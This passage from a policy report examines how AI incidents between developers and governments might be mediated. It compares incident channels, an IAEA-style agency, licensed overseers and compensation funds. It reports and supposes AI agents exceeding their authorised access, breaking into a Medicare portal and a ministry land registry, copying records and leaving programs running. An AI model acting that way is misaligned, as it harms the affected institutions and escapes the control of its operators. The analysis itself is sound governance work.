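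China neither contradicted the White House nor adopted its term for AI. Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesperson saying that China respects the American side's choice of term. The spokesperson then continued to talk about AI. Two days later, another official, Guo Jiakun, called the talks the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

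Two governments can hold talks under different names, but the wording of a mediator's mandate could determine whether the mediator may examine an incident. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people at almost everything, so a developer could argue that a mandate limited to superintelligence doesn't cover an agent that got into an old statistics portal. The White House fact sheet doesn't resolve this because, as Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, it leaves open what would count as an incident.

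When a name is disputed, diplomats often use both versions, as in the UN's "Falkland Islands (Malvinas)". For an AI incident, describing the event without the general term would be simpler. The scope of the mandate needs more care than the name, as three possible mandates for the hypothetical break-in at the health ministry show.

| Wording of the mandate | What it could let in or leave out |
|---|---|
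| "The super intelligence incident at the ministry" | A quarrel about whether the agent was a super intelligence |
| "The incident and its causes" | The developer's training methods, and the case for international testing of all models |
| "Access to the ministry's server in June by software the developer operated" | Little that is unrelated, but attempts on other servers would be left out |

The last version protects best against outside agendas, but it also favours a developer with something to hide. In the Medicare breach, the agent tried another government website before it reached the portal. A mandate limited to the portal would not have covered that attempt. The ministry could ask for wording that covers what the agent did on any of its government's systems, and nothing else.

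### Trade, copyright and other quarrels

American and Chinese officials discussed AI in September during consultations on economic and trade issues, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led the American effort to set up an incident channel. Negotiators who discuss AI and trade in the same week can easily exchange concessions on one subject for concessions on the other.

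The two countries also have grievances about AI itself. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) mentions a memo in which Kratsios accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies. Suppose a Chinese developer's agent accidentally broke into an American laboratory. US officials making that accusation would have trouble treating the break-in as an accident, and the developer might fear that any admission would be used as evidence of theft.

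Friendly countries have such quarrels too. The Australian government had refused to exempt OpenAI and Anthropic from copyright law to train their models, so they have to negotiate licences with Australian rights holders. ČT24, a Czech news channel, relays a Reuters report that the Medicare breach deepened the tension between Australia and American technology companies. There is no report that either side raised copyright in their contacts about the breach. But a trade was at least conceivable, because OpenAI wanted the exemption and the government wanted a better notification practice.

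Linking disputes can make an agreement possible where there was none. For example, a ministry might want at least $3 million to settle a break-in when the developer will pay no more than $2 million. If the ministry also offered a copyright exemption worth $10 million to the developer, the developer would pay up to $12 million for both, and the two sides could settle at $5 million. But the exemption would cost the country's authors $6 million in licence fees, although they had nothing to do with the break-in and took no part in the talks. The ministry would have to receive at least $9 million to compensate them and still have the $3 million it wanted.

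Linkage also favours the side that can make the bigger threats. In August 2025 Trump threatened extra tariffs on countries whose digital taxes or regulations he thought discriminated against American technology companies. A small state that wanted to fine an American developer after a break-in would have to consider what the fine might cost its exporters.

### Who sponsors the mediator?

China, which led the creation of the International Organization for Mediation (IOMed), is the clearest case of a sponsor with wider aims. Brookings' *The purpose and promise of China’s International Organization for Mediation* (2025) traces the idea to a dispute between Ethiopia, Sudan and Egypt over a dam on the Blue Nile. China had helped fund and build the dam, and began trying to mediate in 2021. According to Brookings, China wants IOMed to give developing countries more influence in international law,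 settle disputes over Chinese investments abroad, and raise Hong Kong's standing.

Critics doubt that other countries will see the organisation as impartial. One reason is that China rejected the 2016 arbitration ruling against its claims in the South China Sea. Another is that the ten countries that first announced the project in 2022 were all developing countries friendly to China, and none was Western.

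Sun Jin, the Chinese foreign ministry lawyer who oversaw IOMed's creation, defends it as "a healthy supplement" to existing institutions. Its procedures draw on those of the UN and ICSID, the World Bank's centre for investment disputes, and nobody has to use it or accept its proposals. Chinese officials also argue that developing countries lack fair representation in international courts and arbitration. This argument has some force, since Western bodies have sponsors too. By custom, the United States nominates the president of the World Bank, who chairs ICSID's governing council.

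The voluntary procedure protects parties well against an unfair settlement, because they can reject any terms they dislike. It gives less protection to an American developer worried about its secrets. A mediator in an AI case might learn how an agent found a flaw in a server, and would still know this if the developer withdrew. On the other hand, a Chinese developer might believe a warning from IOMed that it would dismiss from an American mediator, for the reasons Kydd gives in his model of biased mediators.

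Switzerland would look like a safer sponsor, but it has its own aims. Rösti sees a chance for his country to position itself between the great powers, and wants the Geneva summit to present it as a place for innovation. In Blick's *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen* (2026), he warns that too much regulation could keep companies away. His position might reassure the United States and the developers. However, a ministry that wanted a strict duty to report could suspect a Swiss-sponsored mediator of siding with companies and preferring a voluntary certificate, even if it accepted that Switzerland was neutral between Washington and Beijing.

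### What the developers want

Developers also bring wider aims to mediation. According to ABC News' *AI CEOs to brief UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI have both called for slower AI development. Amodei also asked the Security Council for common testing standards and a way to report serious safety incidents internationally. He might press for the same things while settling an incident, perhaps by offering to accept strict tests if the government promised to require them of all developers.

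Such an offer could be sincere and still help the company, because rivals that had spent less on safety would find the tests more expensive. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the same meeting that governments should not accept the companies' claim to be "trapped in a race", according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. A mediator needs to ask only whether a proposed term repairs something that went wrong in this incident, not who is right about the race. By that standard, an agreement could include a promise to monitor the developer's own agents, but not a promise by the ministry to campaign for a treaty.

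Developers also want lighter liability. California is suing OpenAI, and two US senators have proposed making developers liable for hacking by their agents, so a company would like every settlement to describe a break-in as unforeseeable. A ministry interested mainly in repairs might accept that wording. Lawyers could then quote it in another country, where the facts were different and the victims had not been heard. The statement of facts should therefore leave out any judgement about what the developer could have foreseen, unless investigators have examined that question.

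Disputes over government contracts can also complicate mediation. If one of Anthropic's agents broke into a US agency's server, the company might try to settle the incident together with its dispute over the Pentagon's blacklisting, and the government might ask for looser limits on military use in return for forgiving the break-in. Even if the agency only wanted to know which files the agent had copied, it might have to wait until the Pentagon dispute was settled.

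### The Rainbow Warrior settlement

On 10 July 1985, French secret agents sank the *Rainbow Warrior*, a Greenpeace ship, in Auckland harbour, New Zealand. A photographer, Fernando Pereira, drowned. The ship was about to lead a protest against French nuclear tests in the Pacific. France denied responsibility until September, when its prime minister admitted that the agents had acted on orders. New Zealand's police had caught two of the agents, Alain Mafart and Dominique Prieur, who pleaded guilty to manslaughter and received ten-year sentences.

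The incident then became tied to trade. France wanted its imprisoned agents back, and New Zealand complained that France was obstructing some New Zealand exports. New Zealand also feared for its butter exports to Britain, which France could oppose in the European Community. David Lange, New Zealand's prime minister, had insisted that he would not release the agents in exchange for market access. The Dutch prime minister, Ruud Lubbers, whose country then held the Community's presidency, acted as a go-between. In June 1986 the two governments agreed to let the UN Secretary-General, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, settle the whole dispute with a binding ruling. He issued the ruling less than three weeks later.

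| Issue | What the sides wanted | The ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | New Zealand wanted one and France was willing | A formal and unqualified apology from the French prime minister |
| Money | New Zealand asked for at least $9 million; France offered no more than $4 million | $7 million |
| The two agents | France wanted them freed; New Zealand wanted them to stay in custody | Three years at a French military base on Hao, an isolated Pacific island |
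| Trade | New Zealand wanted its exports protected | France was not to oppose agreed levels of butter imports into Britain in 1987 and 1988, or undermine an agreement on sheep and goat meat |
| Later disagreements | | Arbitration |

This was formally arbitration, but the ruling came so quickly that many lawyers think the governments had settled most of the terms in advance. If so, Lubbers did much of the mediation, and Pérez de Cuéllar's name made the result acceptable. Lange could defend the terms much more easily as a United Nations ruling he had obeyed than as a bargain with France.

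Greenpeace was not a party to any of this. It went to a separate arbitration with France, which had agreed to accept liability, and in 1987 the arbitrators awarded it about $8.1 million, more than New Zealand received. France compensated Pereira's family separately.

Separate procedures would suit many AI incidents. If an agent broke into both a ministry and a private company, the company could pursue its losses without waiting for the two governments to settle a trade dispute. Linking an incident to another dispute also does less damage when outsiders can see the link and know when it will end. The ruling's terms on butter, for example, were public and specific, and the main one expired after two years.

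The ruling also succeeded because it left out nuclear testing, which had prompted the protest and was the larger dispute between the two countries. France kept testing in the Pacific until 1996, with a pause in the early 1990s. If New Zealand had insisted on an end to the tests, there would probably have been no settlement in 1986.

France did not keep all its promises. It took Mafart to Paris for medical treatment in December 1987 and did not send him back, and Prieur left Hao in May 1988 because she was pregnant. New Zealand invoked the arbitration clause. In 1990 a tribunal found that France had broken its obligations but did not order the agents to return, because the three years had already run out. Developers' promises about AI models also tend to expire quickly, so a procedure that takes two years to find a breach would be of little use for enforcing them.

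Other parts of the case differ from an AI incident. French officials had ordered the attack, and under international law a state is responsible for what its agents do on its orders. In an AI incident, the intruder is usually a company's software, and possibly neither the company nor its home state intended a break-in. New Zealand knew most of the facts from its own police investigation, whereas a ministry would depend on the developer's logs. New Zealand also held two prisoners whom France badly wanted, and a ministry is unlikely to have anything comparable. Both governments trusted the Secretary-General to rule on trade and prisoners, but the United States might not give his successor the same authority in a case about AI.

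### Keeping wider politics out

A narrow technical mandate is the easiest protection because the parties can write one themselves. It might list the servers, the dates, the repairs and the future notice period, and require written consent from both sides before the mediator takes up anything else. Amodei made a similar argument for treaties when he urged the Security Council to start with "narrow" agreements that every state can support. However, the sides lose trades that might have rescued the talks. They can still agree to add a subject, as France and New Zealand did with butter, but they have to do it openly.

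A mediator's mandate can also be too narrow to serve the public. OpenAI and the investigators of the Hugging Face breach agreed on a set of questions that did not include whether the company's safeguards worked. A regulator or parliamentary committee should remain free to ask questions outside the mediator's mandate.

Joint sponsorship would help most with a standing body that needed money and premises. Switzerland and Singapore, for instance, have different views on international rules, so neither could easily use such a body to promote its own. Two mediators, one close to each side, might also solve part of Kydd's problem, because each could give believable advice to the side that trusted it. But two sponsors can block each other, as the OSCE's members did over the High Commissioner's post in 2020. Sponsors of an AI body would do better to approve a list of mediators in advance and stay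 out of individual cases.

Separating mediation from rule-making is the protection most likely to matter to the United States. The body would issue no standards or general recommendations to governments, and each settlement would state that it set no precedent. China and the countries that want oversight would lose little, since they could keep seeking rules at the UN and use the published facts of each case as evidence. The separation would never be complete, because lawyers will still copy clauses that have worked. After enough cases, Kratsios's successors could still complain that mediation was drifting into rule-making.

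None of these measures would stop a powerful home state from threatening tariffs outside the talks. An affected state could ask the home state for a promise, modelled on the butter terms, not to take trade measures over the incident for two years, but the home state would agree only if it wanted the settlement enough.

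## Which institutions have been proposed, and how would each handle an incident?

A short search for "mediation" and "ombudsman" schemes found no published plan for a body devoted to mediating between AI developers and states, though it may have missed one. Governments and researchers have proposed institutions for related tasks, such as warning a rival state about a runaway agent, inspecting developers or compensating victims.

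The closest proposal is in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which recommends "efficient, impartial, and enforceable dispute channels" for governments, enterprises, researchers and the public. A ministry could therefore bring a developer into the same procedure. The paper names two existing models, the World Trade Organization's dispute system and shipping's York–Antwerp Rules. In the WTO system, governments must first consult each other and can then ask a panel for a ruling. Companies cannot bring cases, and the appeals body has lacked the judges to hear new appeals since December 2019. Under the York–Antwerp Rules, when a crew sacrifices some cargo to save a ship, everyone with property on board shares the loss in proportion to the value of their property. A similar rule could divide the cost of a break-in among several companies whose agents had worked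 together. But both models decide who is right or who pays, which a mediator does not do.

### The US-China incident channel

On 25 September 2026, at the end of a summit in Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up an emergency "communication channel" for AI incidents. According to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), they also agreed to hold a separate dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asks how either government could assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way if AI agents got into the other's sensitive infrastructure.

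President Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026) had reported that they would work out the channel's details there. Afterwards the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Trump announced "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them. The Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. None of these reports states that the channel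 has opened. The two leaders expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

The governments have not said publicly which incidents would justify a call, who would answer it or what each side would have to reveal. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to a website in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A break-in like the one at Medicare would qualify under Triolo's threshold but not Chan's.

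Triolo also pointed out that each government would first need a domestic system that requires developers to report serious incidents. Otherwise an official could pass on only what a company had chosen to reveal. The laws in California and New York don't fill this gap, because developers report to state offices, which have no part in the channel. Chan told AFP that laboratories in China are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation".

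In October, researchers reported a "fleet" of agents linked to Tencent, a Chinese technology company, seeking information from a map app. Tencent replied that some agents had browsed the web in unintended ways while it was evaluating other companies' models, and that it had found no deliberate targeting. An American official could have used the channel to ask Beijing about this, but Beijing might have had only Tencent's statement to offer.

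A government that knows the facts may still be slow to send them. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that bureaucratic capacity may limit the US-China dialogue more immediately than mistrust does, because the dialogue involves many agencies with overlapping mandates. Australia had the same trouble within its own government after the Medicare breach.

### Lessons from incidents at sea

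The best-known agreement of this kind is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. Their warships used to harass each other, and in May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships twice in two days in the Sea of Japan. The agreement required ships that were watching each other to keep clear and signal their intentions, and it forbade crews to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships. After a collision or near miss, each navy sent its account through the other's naval attaché. Delegations from the two navies also met once a year to review the complaints in private.

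Serious incidents became rarer, and the meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when many other contacts stopped. The subject was narrow, the participants understood ships, and neither navy wanted to lose a ship by accident. No third party took part, so two sides that meet regularly and can check what happened may not need a mediator.

Two differences weaken the comparison with AI incidents. The admirals who made the promises commanded the ships, but a US official who promises to keep agents out of Chinese servers does not command the companies that run them. The crews also saw each other and could compare photographs and logs at the next meeting, whereas nobody in Canberra saw the agent enter the Medicare portal.

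Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* starts from the 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, a U.S.-China counterpart to the 1972 agreement. It recommends a standing dialogue in which the two governments would agree on definitions, exchange information routinely, set up procedures for notifying each other of incidents, and consult and review after each one. Technical officials and industry representatives would sit on its subgroups, so developers could explain their logs to the other side's experts, although only the governments would be parties.

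The post-incident review is the part of this plan most like mediation, but either government can stop attending. In August 2022 China cancelled the maritime talks in protest at a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, and they did not resume until April 2024. Triolo thinks that an AI incident channel could remain useful during periods of tension, but that its survival would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

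### An early-warning promise that developers have signed

The US-China channel offers nothing to third countries, and no developer has signed up to it. The Paris Call on AI safety and security, which President Emmanuel Macron of France launched on 9 November 2026, includes both other countries and developers. Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026) lists the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway among the signatories, along with executives from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. One of the Paris Call's three main commitments is to share more information and develop early-warning systems. Macron described this as "better sharing of alerts in the event of a serious incident", in a post translated in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026).

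The French presidency's announcement gave no timetable and no penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The reports also don't mention who would receive an alert, or how soon. But states and developers have signed the same text, which neither the US-China channel nor the proposals for an international agency have achieved. The call is open to new signatories, so a small country could join and then press OpenAI to keep its commitments after an incident, though only by embarrassing it. The signatories could also add a sentence agreeing in advance to mediate disputes about late or incomplete alerts.

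### An agency like the one for nuclear energy

The declaration that Norway and Finland launched on 21 September, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), is more ambitious about institutions and less inclusive of companies. In it, 22 leaders ask developers to accept mandatory testing and independent evaluation, and governments to develop common standards and shared reporting of serious safety incidents. They also want UN member states to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

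Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, also prefers an IAEA-like body within the UN, but he would leave the form open so that nobody rejects the idea just because the UN is involved, as DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* reports. Neither the United States, whose government opposes global oversight, nor China signed the declaration. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the declaration is not binding, creates no agency and does not specify the thresholds.

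A capability threshold would also be a poor trigger for responding to most incidents, because it concerns what a model could do, while a ministry with an intruder on its server needs to know what an agent has done. Shared incident reporting would help more, but the declaration leaves governments to set the deadlines and choose the recipients. Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, signed the declaration after his office learned of the Medicare breach but before he told the public. A promise of shared reporting would therefore need to specify whether a government may repair its own system before it reports an incident.

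Such a duty could work like the one for nuclear accidents. After the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, governments took only five months to conclude a convention on early notification. It requires a state to give details of an accident to the IAEA and to other countries that the radiation could reach. The IAEA then passes the information on to member states that ask for it. An AI agency could do the same through an office open around the clock, which would give a ministry in a small country somewhere to call. But the duty would fall on the developer's home state, so it would work only if that state knew about the incident and had joined the agreement.

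AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights organisation in Berlin, objects that a global agreement would take years while companies carried on as before. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that the EU and the United States could already hold developers accountable by enforcing European law and existing laws against hacking. He may be right about the speed, but EU or US enforcement would protect a country with no AI law only indirectly, by making developers more careful everywhere.

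### The draft treaty and its good offices

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a complete treaty text. The institute considers extinction a likely result of building superintelligence with current methods. The treaty would stop countries from training much more capable models until researchers know how to do so safely.

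The treaty would ban new training runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP, or basic calculations, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about 4 × 10²⁴ by the paper's estimate, four times the limit. Any group of AI chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council that governs the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate inspections.

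Article XI of the treaty deals with suspicions and disagreements. It provides for closed technical sessions and borrows consultation and good offices from the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under that convention, a state with doubts about another's compliance can ask for an explanation, and the other must answer within ten days. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the first state can take the matter to the convention's executive council or request a short-notice inspection. The council can also offer its good offices in a dispute.

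Of the main institutional models, this one comes closest to mediation. Its closed session is useful because experts could examine an agent's logs together without diplomats present and without publishing how the agent got in. But the proposal has three drawbacks for the incidents discussed here. Only states could use the procedure. The treaty permits existing AI models, so an agent running on one could break into a ministry without violating the limits on training. And the US members of the council would be judging an American company in a body their own government helps to lead.

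The political obstacle is even larger. Scher and his co-authors acknowledge that the will to adopt their treaty does not yet exist. In the VOA report, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations suggested that even the modest US-China results of September might be near the limit of what the relationship could bear. Tech Policy Press' *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance* recommends a smaller first step, an agreement that would cover only AI that escapes human control and threatens civilisation, and so would exclude an agent in a land registry. The theory is that rivals would unite against such AI as they would against an alien invasion.

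### Licensed private overseers

In 2019 Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed what they called regulatory markets. A government would decide what safety outcomes it wanted and license private regulators that could achieve them. Developers would have to buy the services of one of these regulators. The regulators would compete to find better ways of checking AI systems, and the government would check the regulators and could withdraw their licences. SB 813, a 2025 California bill, applied a voluntary version of the idea. Developers certified by an approved private body would have gained some protection in lawsuits. The bill did not pass that year.

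An overseer's great advantage after an incident is that its staff would already have access to the developer's systems and know them, so they could preserve the logs on the first day, as embedded evaluators could. A licence would also put the overseer under a legal duty, for instance to inform a victim within 24 hours even if the developer preferred to wait.

The usual objection is that developers would choose their own overseers. An overseer that was strict about an embarrassing break-in might lose the client to a more lenient competitor. Credit rating agencies had this conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, because banks paid them to rate the mortgage securities the banks were selling.

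Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment there to test how much this conflict of interest matters and how to reduce it. They randomly selected some of the plants for a different system, in which they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Under the ordinary system, auditors systematically reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was often higher. The reformed system made the reports much more accurate, and the plants then polluted less.

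A licensing law could copy this by assigning each developer an overseer for a fixed term and collecting the fees through a public fund. Repeating the measurements would be harder, because a second auditor can take another sample from a chimney but cannot make an agent break into the same server again, and would have to work from the same logs as the first.

Assignment also wouldn't make the overseer neutral between a developer and a foreign ministry. The developer's home state would license the overseer, and that state's government might not want to pay foreigners or reveal how American models find flaws. An overseer that had approved the safeguards before the break-in would also have its own reputation to defend, so somebody else should investigate why the safeguards failed.

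### Paying victims without proving fault

Fault is hard to prove when an AI agent acts in a way its developer did not intend. In a 2017 resolution on robots and AI, the European Parliament suggested compulsory insurance, with a compensation fund for damage that no policy covered. The researcher Cristian Trout has argued, from the example of nuclear power, that developers of the most advanced models should be strictly liable for the most serious incidents, up to a limit, and should have to carry insurance. Under strict liability, the victim must prove the damage and its cause but not that the developer was careless.

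Oil shipping has the most developed international system of this kind. The owner of a tanker is strictly liable for an oil spill up to a limit, so victims do not need to prove negligence, and must carry insurance. If that is not enough, victims can claim from an international fund paid for by companies that import large quantities of oil by sea. They can claim even if nobody identifies the ship, provided they show that the oil came from one. This last rule would suit break-ins in which a ministry can tell that an AI agent was responsible but not whose it was.

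A treaty could make states liable for damage that their developers' AI agents cause abroad. Under the 1972 convention on damage by space objects, the state that launches an object is liable for damage on the ground regardless of fault. When the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars, and the Soviet Union paid 3 million in 1981 after direct negotiations. Many satellites now belong to companies, and states can require them to buy insurance and reimburse the treasury. With a similar treaty for AI agents, an affected state would not have to sue in California, but the United States would have to agree to pay for its developers' accidents.

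No-fault payment could also make developers more candid, because admitting fault early would no longer affect who pays. But ordinary liability policies often forbid the customer to admit liability without the insurer's consent, so a policy for AI incidents would have to exempt prompt notice to victims from this rule.

A fund can make developers less careful if they all pay the same into it. Suppose ten developers each cause two incidents a year, and each incident costs $2 million. The fund pays out $40 million a year, so each developer contributes $4 million. If one developer halves its incidents, the total falls to $38 million and each contribution falls to $3.8 million. That developer has prevented $2 million in damage but saved only $200,000.

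The fund could instead make the responsible developer pay the first $1.5 million of every claim and share the rest among all ten developers. Each developer would still pay $4 million a year at the start, $3 million directly and $1 million through the fund. A developer that halved its incidents would pay $2.45 million, saving $1.55 million. But every incident would cost the responsible developer at least $1.5 million, which would give it a reason to hide incidents. To discourage this, the fund might have to charge more for an incident that somebody else discovered first.

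Compensation would also have resolved little in Australia. The government could have claimed the cost of shutting down and replacing the portal, but no fund compensates a state for being notified late.

### The four models compared

The table describes each model as its supporters propose it or as the closest existing example works. The "Agency" entry combines the September declaration with the draft treaty.

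| | Incident channel | Agency | Licensed overseers | Fund or insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may be a party | States | States | The developer, its overseer and the licensing government | Victims, insurers and contributing developers |
| **Are developers parties?** | **No**, though they could advise | **No** | **Yes** | **Yes** |
| Trigger | Undefined; perhaps serious unauthorised access | A capability threshold, an incident report or a suspected breach | Whatever the licence specifies | A loss that an AI system caused |
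| Access to evidence | What the home state shares | Explanations and inspections | Broad, inside the company | The victim's bills, and the developer's logs if the cause is disputed |
| Confidentiality | Private unless a government publishes | Closed technical sessions | Set by the licence and contract | Claims mostly private |
| Outcome | A warning and an explanation | Findings, good offices or pressure to comply | Repairs and new safeguards | Payment |
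| Fallback | Ordinary diplomacy | Sanctions, under the draft treaty | Loss of certification or licence | A lawsuit |
| Funding | Governments | Member states | Developers' fees | Developers' premiums or levies |
| Status in late November 2026 | US and China agreed to one; no report that it has opened | A declaration and a draft | Proposals and an unsuccessful bill | Proposals for AI; working systems for oil and space |

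The Paris Call doesn't fit any column neatly. It resembles a channel to which developers have agreed, but so far without the channel.

### One break-in under each model

Suppose a US developer is testing an agent, and the agent enters the land registry of a justice ministry in a small country with no AI law. It copies 3,000 property records and leaves a program running on the server. The developer's staff discover this ten days later, and the ministry has not noticed. Closing the registry, cleaning the server and checking the records will cost the ministry $600,000. The developer has no office in the country and few customers there.

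With today's institutions, the ministry would depend on the developer sending an email. The table shows each model as if it were fully working and both countries had joined it. The times run from when the developer's staff discover the break-in.

| | After 48 hours | After 15 days | After six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | A US official warns the ministry, if the developer has reported the break-in and it meets the threshold | The two governments have exchanged a technical summary | They may discuss the case at a review meeting; nobody has promised to pay |
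| Agency | Its duty office passes on the US notice | The United States has answered the country's formal questions | Experts have held a closed session, and the agency has offered its good offices |
| Licensed overseer | The overseer has secured the logs and, if the licence requires it, told the ministry | It has a first account of the cause and has ordered changes | The developer has made the changes or risks its licence |
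| Fund or insurance | Nothing, unless somebody has told the ministry | The ministry has filed a claim and may have an advance | The fund has paid the costs that the ministry can document |

The first 48 hours matter most because the program is still running on the server. The overseer would be the fastest, since it doesn't have to wait for a company lawyer to decide that the incident should be reported to the US government. The channel could be nearly as fast if the United States had a strict reporting law. Under Chan's threshold, though, the US official would probably not call at all, because the incident involves a land registry rather than a hospital and nobody has yet suffered serious harm.

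If the agency copies the ten-day deadline from the Chemical Weapons Convention, it has an advantage over the channel by the fifteenth day. The ministry can put its questions on the record, and other members would see if the United States did not answer. The ministry still cannot question the developer. In the channel, American officials can answer as fully or as vaguely as they like.

After six months, the institutions' results would hardly overlap. The ministry might have received a warning through the channel, an explanation from the agency and most of its $600,000 from the fund, and the developer might have repaired its testing system under the overseer's orders. But nobody would yet have required the developer to delete the 3,000 copied records, prove the deletion or call a named person at the ministry next time. A mediator could put these three commitments into one agreement. The overseer's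 investigators may need the copies as evidence, so the agreement would have to settle who keeps them and until when.

A mediator would struggle without the other institutions, because the country has no law to threaten the developer with and no market the developer would miss. If the fund could pay the ministry first and then reclaim more from a developer that had refused to cooperate, the developer would have a financial reason to attend mediation. Oil pollution funds can similarly pay victims and then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

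### Choices that a mediation body would have to make

The founders would first have to decide how a case begins. If both sides must agree to mediation after each incident, an indifferent developer can decline. Developers could instead consent in advance, by signing something like the Paris Call or as a condition of a licence or insurance policy. They would probably want limits in return, such as a cap on the length of the talks and the right to leave after the first meeting.

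A developer may have many incidents to report at once, as OpenAI did, and most will not need a mediator. The body could take only disputes still unresolved two weeks after the first notice, or only those above a certain cost. A cost threshold would be simpler to apply, but it would exclude cases like the Medicare one, where the complaint was about late notice.

The home state's role is the hardest choice. A veto would let the United States block any claim against its developers. But even with no role, it could stop a developer from handing over technical records, and the mediator might learn of this only after weeks of talks. One compromise would make the home state an observer that can object to the release of particular records but must explain each objection to a technical expert. The expert would then tell the ministry whether the missing records matter. American officials might refuse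 to explain their objections to a foreigner, so the expert might need a US security clearance, and the ministry would have to trust someone Washington had approved.

A case that needed 20 days of a mediator's time at $3,000 a day and 25 days of a technical expert's at $2,000 a day would cost $110,000. If the two sides split this equally, the ministry with the land registry would pay $55,000 to pursue $600,000, without knowing whether it would succeed. Developers could pay for everything through a levy, but this would raise some suspicion that the mediators work for them. A levy fixed by law or by contract for several years would be safer than fees for each case, because a company could not reduce its payment after a settlement it disliked. Governments could also contribute, if the parties accepted them as sponsors.

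Mediators would also need legal protection, because a prosecutor or plaintiff might summon them to testify about what the developer's engineers had admitted. Officials of international organisations are usually immune from such demands, but a private mediator's protection depends on the laws of each country involved. Founders who choose a small private body because it is quick to set up would have to check whether a court in California or the affected state could force it to hand over its files.

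It is also unclear whether an institution that mediates could take on other functions. *International AI Institutions*, the Institute for Law & AI's review of models that others have proposed, leaves the compatibility of different functions to further research. Mediation might combine well with a compensation fund, since an agreed statement of facts would make claims easier to assess. An agency that inspects developers, or an overseer that can revoke their certificates, would be less suitable as a mediator. Engineers would be reluctant to tell a mediator what had gone wrong if an inspector worked at the same institution, even if the rules forbade the two to talk.

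Finally, the founders would have to decide what happens when a developer refuses to take part or breaks an agreement. A private body could publish the refusal, and an insurer could raise the premium. If the body relied on governments to impose fines, it could not help the countries that need it most, because they have no law that allows such fines.
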